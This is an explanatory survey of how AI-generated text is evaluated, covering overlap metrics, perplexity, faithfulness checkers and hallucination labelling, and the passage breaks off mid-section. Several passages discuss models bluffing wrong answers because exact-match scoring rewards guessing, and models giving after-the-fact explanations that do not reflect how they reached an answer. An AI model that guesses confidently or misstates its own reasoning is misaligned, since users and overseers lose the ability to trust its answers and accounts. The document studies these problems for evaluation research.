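# Plausibility Proxies and Faithfulness in the Evaluation of AI-Generated Text

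## What the terms mean and why stand-ins are used

Language models write summaries, answer questions, draft legal memos and give reasons for their own decisions. People who rely on these outputs need to know whether they are good, which usually means whether they are correct. A summary should match the article, an answer should be true, and the stated reasons should be the ones that led to the answer. Evaluators rarely measure these properties directly. Instead, they compute something easier to obtain, such as the number of words an output shares with a human-written text, the share of readers who prefer it, or a score from a second model. This measure is a proxy for the target, the property the evaluator wants to know about.

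A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with the target. A common cause of failure is plausibility, meaning how convincing a text is to its reader, whether or not it is right. Fluent, well-organised text tends to score well on many easily applied measures, and language models produce such text whether they are right or wrong. Models that write out long intermediate steps before answering may make this worse. Their mistakes come inside an orderly argument, and users find them harder to detect, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

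### What it costs to measure the target

Careful human judgement is slow and expensive. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, experts needed about 50 minutes to assess one answer against all its criteria. The whole dataset took 24,447 hours and cost $262,316, at an average wage of under $11 an hour. Specialists charge far more. *Metric Match* (2026) puts labelling by oncologists at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours each. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected some 3,000 judgements from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks and valued the time at about $48,500, though much of the work was pro bono.

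In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labeling TikTok comments for hate speech cost 8.3 cents per label with a paid human annotator and about 0.1 cents with GPT-5.2. Checking a legal memo takes much longer than labeling a comment, so the cost gap is probably wider for expert work.

Budgets limit how much anyone can check by hand. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave annotators only 500 of their 11,334 test articles because judging the full set would have cost too much. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, graded models' answers to 817 questions by hand and also trained a model to test whether it could do the grading more cheaply. A developer who wants to compare a new version of a system every week largely has to automate the checking.

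Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers have to use proxies to judge whether its explanations are accurate, however large their budget. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### The court example

Suppose a model has to summarise a news item that contains the sentence "The court upheld the ban on Tuesday." Here are three possible outputs:

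- Output A: "On Tuesday the court lifted the ban."
- Output B: "Judges kept the prohibition in place."
- Output C: "The court upheld the ban on Tuesday by five votes to four." The vote count is correct, but the news item does not contain it.

Output A reads as well as the original but reverses the ruling, while Output B reports the ruling correctly even though it shares only the word "the" with the source.

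| Output | Does the source support it? | Is it true, if the source is right? | Is it true, if the court really lifted the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Not the vote count | Yes | No |

Source faithfulness means that the document supports everything in the text. Factuality means that the text is true of the world, whatever the document contains. The last column shows how the two can conflict. If the reporter got the ruling wrong, a faithful summary repeats the error, while the summary that misstated the article happens to be correct. An evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand which property matters, presumably faithfulness for a contract summary and factuality for a medical question. Neither property requires completeness, so Output B is faithful even though it leaves out the day.

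Maynez and colleagues sorted failures of source faithfulness into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. The plainest case is a flat contradiction, as in Output A, but the category is wider. One system they examined called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London when nothing in the article indicated that he had held the office. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the document does not contain, like the vote count in Output C. Paraphrases such as Output B and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

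The word "hallucination" is a little misleading here, because an extrinsic hallucination can be true. Maynez and colleagues give the example of the year 2016, which both a model and a human writer added to summaries of an election story that did not contain it. They considered such additions acceptable when correct, but acknowledged that researchers had not reached a consensus. Unsupported additions seem to be the main problem in summaries of long documents. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) classes 95% of the faithfulness errors in summaries of book-length texts as extrinsic and 5% as intrinsic. If that holds more widely, a checker that detects only contradictions will miss most faithfulness errors.

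How much outside knowledge a summary may draw on is partly a matter of taste. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) discusses an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus wearing the green jacket, which a model summarised as Nicklaus winning the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would see this as a paraphrase, while anyone else would see an unsupported claim. The paper puts such sentences in a separate category, "Out-Dependent", for claims that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. On average, about 9% of the sentences in models' summaries fell into this category, while outright hallucinations made up about 6% for a strong model such as GPT-5. A benchmark's results can therefore depend heavily on how its annotators treat Output C. The scheme also assumes that the document and the world never conflict, so it does not cover the case of the mistaken reporter.

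Truthfulness is a property of a model rather than of a single text. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful but useless, so they scored informativeness separately. The best model they tested in 2021, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative.

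Other targets concern how the model arrived at its output. Suppose a model writes that the court upheld the ban and, when asked why, replies that the article reported the ruling. The model may have taken the ruling from the article, or it may have relied on a pattern in its training data, that courts usually uphold bans of this kind, and made up the explanation afterwards. The explanation is faithful only if the article led the model to its answer, but readers can't tell this from the reply because the wording is the same in both cases. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Most later work follows this distinction.

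Citation faithfulness applies the same idea to references. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for it in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*: the model must have retrieved the cited document, the document must support the statement, and it must have causally affected the statement. For example, a citation is correct but unfaithful if the model uses a fact it learned in training to answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attaches a document that supports the answer.

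### One word for several targets

Papers use "faithfulness" both for the match between a text and its source and for the match between an explanation and the model's process, often without specifying which. Wang and colleagues complain that many researchers confuse the two. They cite a survey that defines unfaithful output as output that diverges from the user's input or from itself, which leaves out the model's reasoning. Wallat and colleagues found similar confusion in research on citations, where earlier papers had used "answer faithfulness" to mean citation correctness. A buyer who sees a high faithfulness score for a search assistant may conclude that the assistant relied on its sources, when the evaluator only checked that the sources agree with the answer.

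The meaning of "hallucination" has shifted in much the same way. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word first meant text not grounded in the input and later came to include factually wrong text, often where there is no source document.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured what this vagueness costs. They studied benchmarks that pair each question with a short reference answer, and wrote down two rules that researchers might follow in labelling a model's answer a hallucination:

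- Under the faithfulness rule, one claim without support in the reference is enough.
- Under the factual rule, a claim must contradict the reference or be a specific falsehood.

With the source sentence as the reference, Output A fails both rules and Output B passes both. The rules give different results for Output C, which is a hallucination under the faithfulness rule but a good answer under the factual rule.

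A human annotator labelled 900 answers by the factual rule, and seven judge models (language models prompted to grade other models' outputs) labelled the same answers under prompts written for each rule. On 300 answers from the model Llama-3-8B, GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt flagged 110 answers that the annotator had accepted, compared with 20 with the factual prompt. The answers and the name of the label stayed the same, so the change of prompt alone removed most of GPT-5.4's false alarms. For Claude Opus 4.7 the numbers were 27 and 17, so the effect of a vague instruction varies by model. The study covers only short English questions and answers from fairly small models.

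### Comparing a proxy with its target

To test a proxy, evaluators collect gold labels on a sample of outputs, which are judgements they treat as correct, usually from careful human annotators. When the proxy and the gold labels are both scores on a scale, evaluators usually compare them using a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Spearman's correlation uses only rank order, so it equals 1 if the proxy puts the outputs in exactly the same order as the annotators do. A correlation averages over the whole sample, so it can be high even when the proxy fails badly on a small group of outputs.

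A two-by-two table is more informative for yes-or-no judgements. In an invented set of 100 summaries, 90 are faithful and 10 are not. Eight of the unfaithful summaries are fluent, like Output A, and two are garbled. The proxy is a fluency score, and the evaluator accepts any summary that scores above a cut-off.

| | Faithful by gold label | Unfaithful by gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy accepts | 88 | 8 |
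| Proxy rejects | 2 | 2 |

The proxy agrees with the gold label on 90 summaries out of 100, the same score it would get by accepting every summary unread. Its false positive rate, the share of bad outputs that it accepts as good, is 8 in 10, and those eight are the fluent, wrong summaries that a reader is most likely to believe. Balanced accuracy reflects this weakness because it averages the success rate on good outputs with the success rate on bad ones. Here it is (88/90 + 2/10) / 2, or about 0.59, where random guessing gives 0.5. Many papers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and is about 0.24 here.

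Real judges can look like this too. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a judge that examined 1,000 responses, 200 of which broke a rule. It missed 160 of the 200 and still had an accuracy of 84%, with a balanced accuracy of 0.60. (They count a violation as the "positive", as many papers do, so a false positive in their tables is a good response that the judge flagged by mistake, the reverse of the definition above.)

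Collot and colleagues also work out what such errors do to comparisons between systems. Let x be the share of a system's outputs that are good, T the share of good outputs that the proxy accepts, and F the false positive rate. The proxy then accepts a share y of all outputs:

y = T·x + F·(1 − x)

If two systems differ in faithfulness by Δx, their measured scores differ by (T − F)·Δx. In the invented table, T is 0.98 and F is 0.80, so an improvement of ten percentage points raises the score by only 1.8 points. This calculation optimistically assumes that T and F are the same for both systems. If a model learns to make its errors more fluent, F rises and its score increases even though it is no more faithful.

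*Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Psychologists have long used the term for tests of personality, which nobody can verify directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two classic requirements. Different measures of the same property should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with measures of other properties (discriminant validity). A faithfulness score that correlates with fluency as strongly as it does with other faithfulness scores fails the second requirement.

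Whether a side won its case is an invalid proxy for the quality of its legal brief. The result is public and free to look up, but Yang and colleagues point out that strong briefs lose on bad facts and weak ones win when the law is clearly on their side. They are also wary of agreement between raters, because people who grade alike may all be responding to surface cues only loosely connected with quality. Gold labels could have the same problem, even when annotators agree closely.

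## Matching a reference and scoring fluency

Many automatic scores compare an output with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same task. Others need no reference and measure how predictable the output's wording is. Researchers developed ROUGE to judge what a summary covers and BLEU to judge translations, but they have since used both as proxies for faithfulness and even truth.

### From text to number

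ROUGE-1 counts the words that an output and its reference have in common. If the output has c words, the reference has r words and they share m of them (counting repeats), precision is m/c and recall is m/r. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (c + r)

If the reference is "the court upheld the ban on Tuesday", the false summary "the court lifted the ban on Tuesday" shares six of its seven words with the reference and scores 12/14, or 0.86. The faithful summary "judges kept the prohibition in place" shares only "the" and scores 2/13, or 0.15.

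ROUGE-2 applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L replaces m with the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU uses precision only. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference (p1), does the same for runs of two, three and four words (p2 to p4), and combines them:

BLEU = B · (p1 · p2 · p3 · p4)^(1/4)

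Without the brevity penalty B, a very short output could score well. B equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter.

| Summary | Faithful? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court lifted the ban on Tuesday | No | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Judges kept the prohibition in place | Yes | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| The court upheld the ban on Tuesday by five votes to four | Not the vote count | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

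The faithful paraphrase comes last in every column. (Its BLEU score is zero because it shares no pair of words with the reference. Evaluators normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such zeros are rare.)

BERTScore is designed to give credit for paraphrase. A neural network, BERT, turns each word into a vector that depends on the sentence around it. For every word in the output, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the reference and averages these similarities to get precision. It does the same for every word in the reference to get recall, then computes F1 as before. "Prohibition" can get partial credit for resembling "ban". But "lifted" probably gets partial credit for resembling "upheld" too, since both verbs appear in similar sentences about courts and bans.

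Perplexity needs no reference. A language model assigns each word w a probability p given the words before it, and for a text of N words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between four equally likely words. Evaluators usually read a low value as a sign of fluency. If the model assigns "lifted" twice the probability of "upheld" after "the court", and all else is equal, the false sentence has a perplexity about 9% lower than the true one. If the ratio were reversed, the false sentence's perplexity would be about 10% higher. The differences are small because the word that decides whether the sentence is true contributes only one seventh of the average.

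### How well the scores track faithfulness in summaries

The court example could be an exception, so researchers compared the scores with human judgements. Maynez and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2020, on systems that are now obsolete. They took 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, and collected five summaries of each, one from each of four models and one by a journalist. Three trained annotators marked every passage that the article didn't support. For summaries with unsupported passages, annotators then checked whether the content was true, using Wikipedia and Google when the article wasn't enough to tell.

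| Score | Spearman's correlation with faithfulness | Spearman's correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The ROUGE and BERTScore correlations are very weak. Textual entailment, a model's estimate of whether one text implies another, had a much stronger correlation of 0.43, though this is still only moderate. One system turned an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London into a sentence about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" winning the mayoralty. The sentence got the name, the party and the event wrong but had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.46, higher than the best system's average of 0.38 over all 500 articles.

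BERTS2S, the only one of the four systems pretrained on large amounts of general text, had both the highest ROUGE-1 score and the largest share of faithful summaries. However, only 27% of its summaries were faithful, which a developer could not have told from its ROUGE score of 0.38. Among the other three systems, faithfulness fell as ROUGE-1 rose, although the ROUGE differences between them were too small to be significant.

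The usefulness of word overlap seems to depend on how much the summaries copy from the article. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) compared XSum with CNN/DailyMail, a dataset whose references are bullet-point highlights. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail mostly copied or trimmed the article's sentences, while models trained on XSum rephrased them. In summaries by one system, BERTSUM, 15% of word pairs were absent from the article on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 76% on XSum. Annotators' average faithfulness rating for the system was 95% on CNN/DailyMail and 61% on XSum.

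Durmus and colleagues measured overlap both ways, against the article and against the reference:

| Spearman's correlation with faithfulness | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 against the article | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-1 against the reference | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore against the article | 0.11 | 0.11 |

None of the XSum correlations differs significantly from zero. A word that is missing from the article suggests an unfaithful sentence when a model mostly copies, but not when it rephrases everything, because faithful and unfaithful sentences are then both full of new words. The CNN/DailyMail correlations might have been higher if the study had included sentences copied word for word, which are easy cases for a measure of overlap.

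Using vectors didn't make BERTScore a reliable measure of faithfulness. In one of Durmus and colleagues' examples, the article reports that only about 2,500 black poplars survive in the UK, while the summary says Northern Ireland's trees won recognition from a Welsh architecture trust. Both sentences are about trees, and BERTScore gave the pair 0.83. The study's entailment model, an older design, showed no significant correlation on either dataset, so the advantage Maynez and colleagues found for entailment probably depends on the model.

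### When the reference is unfaithful too

XSum's references are the opening sentences of BBC articles, where journalists put facts that they don't repeat later. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of these references, a higher share than for two of the four models, counting only words that all three annotators marked as unsupported. The added facts were presumably true, but a system that sees only the rest of the article would have to guess them to match the reference.

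Rewarding overlap with such references therefore works against faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues showed this by using the entailment model to pick the best-supported of the four models' summaries for each article. Compared with using BERTS2S alone, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9 on a 100-point scale. Part of the drop was inevitable because the other three systems had lower ROUGE scores to begin with. Still, a team that tracked only ROUGE would have rejected the more faithful option.

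### ROUGE as a label for true and false

The practice continued despite these findings, but ROUGE's role was less visible in research on hallucination detectors, which try to flag a model's false answers without looking them up. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and many of them have labeled an answer false if it overlapped too little with a short reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined this habit, using the common ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3.

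In one of its examples, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The reference was "1813", so only one of the answer's twelve words matched, and the answer scores 0.15 and counts as a hallucination. In another example, a model was asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had and answered "23 episodes". The reference was "24 episodes", so the answer scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

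For the human study, three annotators labelled 200 answers by the model Mistral-7B to questions that people had typed into Google. ROUGE caught 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong, but it also flagged many correct ones. Just 40% of the answers it flagged really were wrong. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, caught the same share of wrong answers, and 74% of its flags were right. The sample makes ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary answers, because the study deliberately sought out cases where ROUGE and the judge conflicted. (They can't have conflicted on all 200, as the appendix implies, since two measures that always disagree cannot both catch 96% of the errors.)

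The effect is also large on the full question sets. When Mistral answered the Google questions without sample answers in its prompt, ROUGE marked 7.8% of its answers correct and the judge marked 39.0% correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* then tested several published detectors with both sets of labels. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for Mistral on the Google questions:

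| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the answer's words were | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore | How much the model's internal states vary over ten attempts | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | How much ten attempts differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Answer length | Number of words or word pieces | 0.934 | 0.634 |

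The perplexity detector's score fell by 31% from its starting value. The abstract reports the drop as 45.9% because it divides the loss by the lower, final score. More tellingly, the detector lost most of its advantage over guessing. With Llama-3.1-8B the changes were mostly smaller, and on a trivia dataset the perplexity detector improved from 0.733 to 0.789.

The bottom row of the table helps explain the other results, because long answers get low ROUGE scores whether or not they are correct. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens (words or word pieces) consistently fell below the cut-off. A detector that responds to length will therefore agree with ROUGE, and Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In another experiment, repeating the sentences of an answer four times raised the measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no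 information. Some of the field's apparent progress probably came from getting better at detecting long answers.

The better labels are still a proxy, since they come from GPT-4o-mini and a quarter of its flags in the human study were wrong. They also offer little support for BERTScore as a replacement, because it agreed with them less than ROUGE did for both models in the same setting, without sample answers.

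### Why likely text isn't always true

Perplexity did better in some of these tests than its poor results with Mistral suggest. When *The Illusion of Progress* included five sample answers in the prompt, perplexity predicted the judge's labels for Llama with an average AUROC of 0.78, as well as any detector in the study. Models tend to give their wrong answers lower probability, but some falsehoods are still very probable text.

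Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA around these cases, which they call imitative falsehoods. A model learns to assign high probability to the kind of text it saw in training, so if people often write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a model that has learned that text well will repeat the claim. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

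This pattern held more generally in 2021. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percentage points less truthful than one 60 times smaller. In the multiple-choice version of the test, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to true and false answers, no model did significantly better than chance. Lin and colleagues had partly selected the questions for their ability to fool GPT-3, so odd phrasing might have caused the failures. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these new questions. GPT-Neo/J also showed the original trend, although nobody had selected the questions to fool it.

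TruthfulQA also tested ROUGE-1 as a grader, by checking whether an answer was closer to a true reference or to a false one. ROUGE-1 matched the human label on 89% of the largest GPT-3's answers, but calling every answer false would have matched 80%. On human-written answers, it matched 72%, while calling every answer true would have matched 94%.

The link between size and falsehood did not last. An appendix reports that a newer group of models did better than the original GPT-3. The group included InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web. In the newer families with several sizes, scores rose with size again among the largest models. WebGPT did best but still trailed the human baseline by a wide margin. All of these systems are several generations old. The 817 questions have also been public since 2021, so a current model's high score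 could partly reflect memorised answers and would be weak evidence of how it handles questions outside the set.

False training data is not the only cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would produce falsehoods even if everything it read were true. Their proof turns a language model into a classifier. Given a plausible statement, the classifier calls it valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold, and invalid otherwise. If the classifier often gets this wrong, the model must also generate errors:

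error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after initial training. For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern lets a model work out a date it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the bound implies that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies to models fresh from their initial training and doesn't prevent a later version from saying "I don't know".

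### Accuracy tests that reward guessing

Whether models say "I don't know" may depend on how evaluators grade them. Many question-answering tests use exact match, which gives one point if the answer is the same as the reference (usually ignoring capitals and punctuation) and zero otherwise. This rewards guessing, even though it appears to measure truthfulness directly. If a model believes its best answer is right with probability p, it can expect to earn p points on average by answering and none by saying "I don't know". Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even if the model is picking someone's birthday at random.

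Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam on which students bluff. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. "Sometime in autumn" would have been correct, but an exact-match grader would give that answer zero.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs λ points, the expected score for answering is

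p · 1 − (1 − p) · λ

which is positive only if p > λ/(1 + λ). An evaluator who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set

λ = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3, and for 90% it is 9.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, models A and B both answer 60 correctly. On the other 40, A responds "I don't know", while B guesses and gets 8 right.

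| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 | −28 |

By the definition used for TruthfulQA, A is perfectly truthful and B makes 32 false statements, but B leads on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing, and that the scoring on those leaderboards should change. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and notes that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can always abstain.

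Benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty do reward guessing, but this doesn't show how many hallucinations the incentive causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks of this kind, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. But SWE-bench tests models on fixing software bugs, and it is hard to see how its scoring would teach a model to make up facts such as a person's birthday.

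Experiments that change the reward during training offer more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" considerably reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that use the fixed penalty, one with λ = 1 and one that trains a separate model for each value of λ. It objects that each penalty fixes a single confidence threshold, and proposes a training method with finer control over that threshold. Such control is useful because a doctor and a quiz player would presumably choose different thresholds.

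Penalties work as intended only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will keep answering and losing points. Penalties also magnify grading mistakes. If the grader rejects correct answers for being wordy, as ROUGE did with *Pride and Prejudice*, a penalty of 3 turns a correct answer into a heavy loss, and a model could learn to abstain on questions it can answer.

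### Where these scores are still useful

Exact match works when an answer has one accepted form, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, provided the scoring accounts for abstention. ROUGE becomes more reliable when outputs follow the reference's format. In *The Illusion of Progress*, ROUGE's AUROC against the judge's labels rose from 0.88 to 0.92 for Llama and from 0.83 to 0.88 for Mistral when the prompt included five short sample answers.

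For summaries, ROUGE roughly indicates whether a system has selected the same content as a human writer, which is why Maynez and colleagues recommend keeping it alongside entailment. A system could pass an entailment check by copying the article's first sentence every time, and comparing its output with references would help expose this. ROUGE is also easy to compute, and a sudden fall between two versions of the same system is a sign that something has broken.

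Perplexity remains a reasonable measure of how well a model predicts text, and very high values can help find garbled output. A low value is weaker evidence of quality, especially because human raters are also more likely to miss fluent errors.

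## Automatic checks of a text against its source

In Maynez and colleagues' test, a model's estimate of entailment tracked faithfulness about twice as closely as word overlap did. Consistency checkers apply the same idea. They score how well the source document supports an output, which measures faithfulness to the source rather than factuality and requires no human-written reference.

### From two texts to one score

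Most checkers work in three steps:

1. They split the source into sentences or longer chunks, and the output into sentences. (Some split the output further, into single claims, as the next section explains.)
2. A model scores each pair of source chunk and output sentence for entailment.
3. The checker aggregates the scores. Each output sentence keeps its best score, because one supporting passage is enough. The checker then takes the average or the minimum over all the sentences.

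If e(d, s) is the entailment score of sentence s given chunk d, and the source has K chunks, then

support(s) = max( e(d₁, s), …, e(d_K, s) )

Suppose the news item reads "The court upheld the ban on Tuesday. Opponents said they would appeal." Here are invented scores for a summary with one faithful sentence and one false one:

| Summary sentence | Score against "The court upheld…" | Score against "Opponents said…" | Support |
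|---|---|---|---|
| Judges kept the prohibition in place. | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Opponents won their case. | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average support is 0.52 and the minimum is 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.5, this summary passes if the checker uses the average but fails if it uses the minimum.

Splitting the source can also cause errors. For example, "Opponents will appeal against Tuesday's ruling" follows from the two source sentences together, but neither supports it alone. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) measured this effect by running one checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck, on whole documents and then on chunks of 500 tokens. On long documents, it accepted sentences 6% less often when given only chunks. The drop occurred mainly in sentences whose wording came from several chunks. On 8 of 11 datasets, more than 10% of these sentences changed from supported to unsupported, while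 fewer than 5% changed the other way.

### Four kinds of checker

Question-answering checkers turn the output into questions, answer each one from the output and again from the source, and report the share of answers that match. For Output A, the question "What did the court do with the ban?" gets the answer "lifted it" from the output and "upheld it" from the source, which exposes the error. FEQA is one such checker, and QuestEval is a later one. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, point out that a badly worded question or a wrong answer from the question-answering model makes the result unreliable. They also consider the method less suited to text that rephrases or draws inferences.

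Entailment checkers such as SummaC score sentence pairs with a general-purpose entailment model and aggregate the results. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), the researchers who first applied this approach to summaries, in 2019, found that standard entailment datasets transferred poorly to the task.

Trained checkers learn the task from examples. FactCC, an early one, learned from data made by automatically altering sentences from articles. AlignScore learned from several tasks that involve comparing two texts, and MiniCheck from unfaithful examples that GPT-4 wrote. HHEM comes from Vectara, a company whose customers use language models to answer questions from their own documents. Vectara keeps most of the training details confidential. The open version of HHEM has only 110 million parameters, so it needs very little compute.

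The remaining option is to prompt a language model with the source and the output and ask whether they agree. In Malin and colleagues' review, this was commonly the method that correlated best with human judgement. It costs more per check than a small trained model. (Later sections cover judge models that grade general quality.)

### How often checkers are right

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared many checkers on four sets of summaries with human labels. These are balanced accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

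| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

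The AggreFact summaries come from older systems, and the rest come from large language models. Several of the small checkers did much worse on the newer summaries. Splitting summaries into claims raised HHEM's accuracy on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7% but lowered Bespoke-MiniCheck's average over the four sets, so it doesn't reliably help.

FaithBench contains 75 articles with ten summaries each, and even the best detectors scored near 50% in its original paper. Its developers chose the articles because detectors often disagreed about their summaries, which makes low scores partly inevitable. If two detectors disagree on every item, one of them is wrong each time, so their accuracies average 50%, however accurate they are on other texts. The developers used HHEM and GPT-4o, among other detectors, to make this selection. The FaithBench column is therefore a poor guide to performance on ordinary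 summaries. However, AlignScore and MiniCheck were not used in the selection and still scored between 50% and 56%, so the items do seem hard for checkers in general.

Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, checks a summary by giving a judge model the nine other summaries of the same article, with human annotators' notes on what is wrong in each. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best prompt without examples.

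FaithJudge still accepted 74 of the 396 summaries that annotators had marked as clearly unfaithful, a false positive rate of 19%, and it rejected 27 of the 203 faithful ones. It was less consistent on summaries that add true information absent from the article, like Output C's vote count, and accepted 50 of these 84. The headline accuracy excludes these borderline cases. Some of the gain may also come from different models making the same mistake about an article, since the judge's prompt then contains the answer. FaithJudge needs labelled summaries of every article it checks, so it suits a benchmark with a fixed set of articles but can't check a new document.

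Newer models vary widely as detectors. On the English items in one part of the benchmark from *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was 84.9% accurate and GPT-5.4 was 71.3% accurate. The benchmark also covers factual errors and mistakes by AI agents, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for summaries.

### Copying, length and other shortcuts

Copied sentences are usually faithful, so a checker could do fairly well just by detecting copying. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, investigated this using human ratings of 16 summarisation systems on CNN/DailyMail. They measured copying by density, the average length of the passages a summary takes from the article. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings but at 0.59 with density. For DAE, a checker that tests the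 grammatical links between words, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76.

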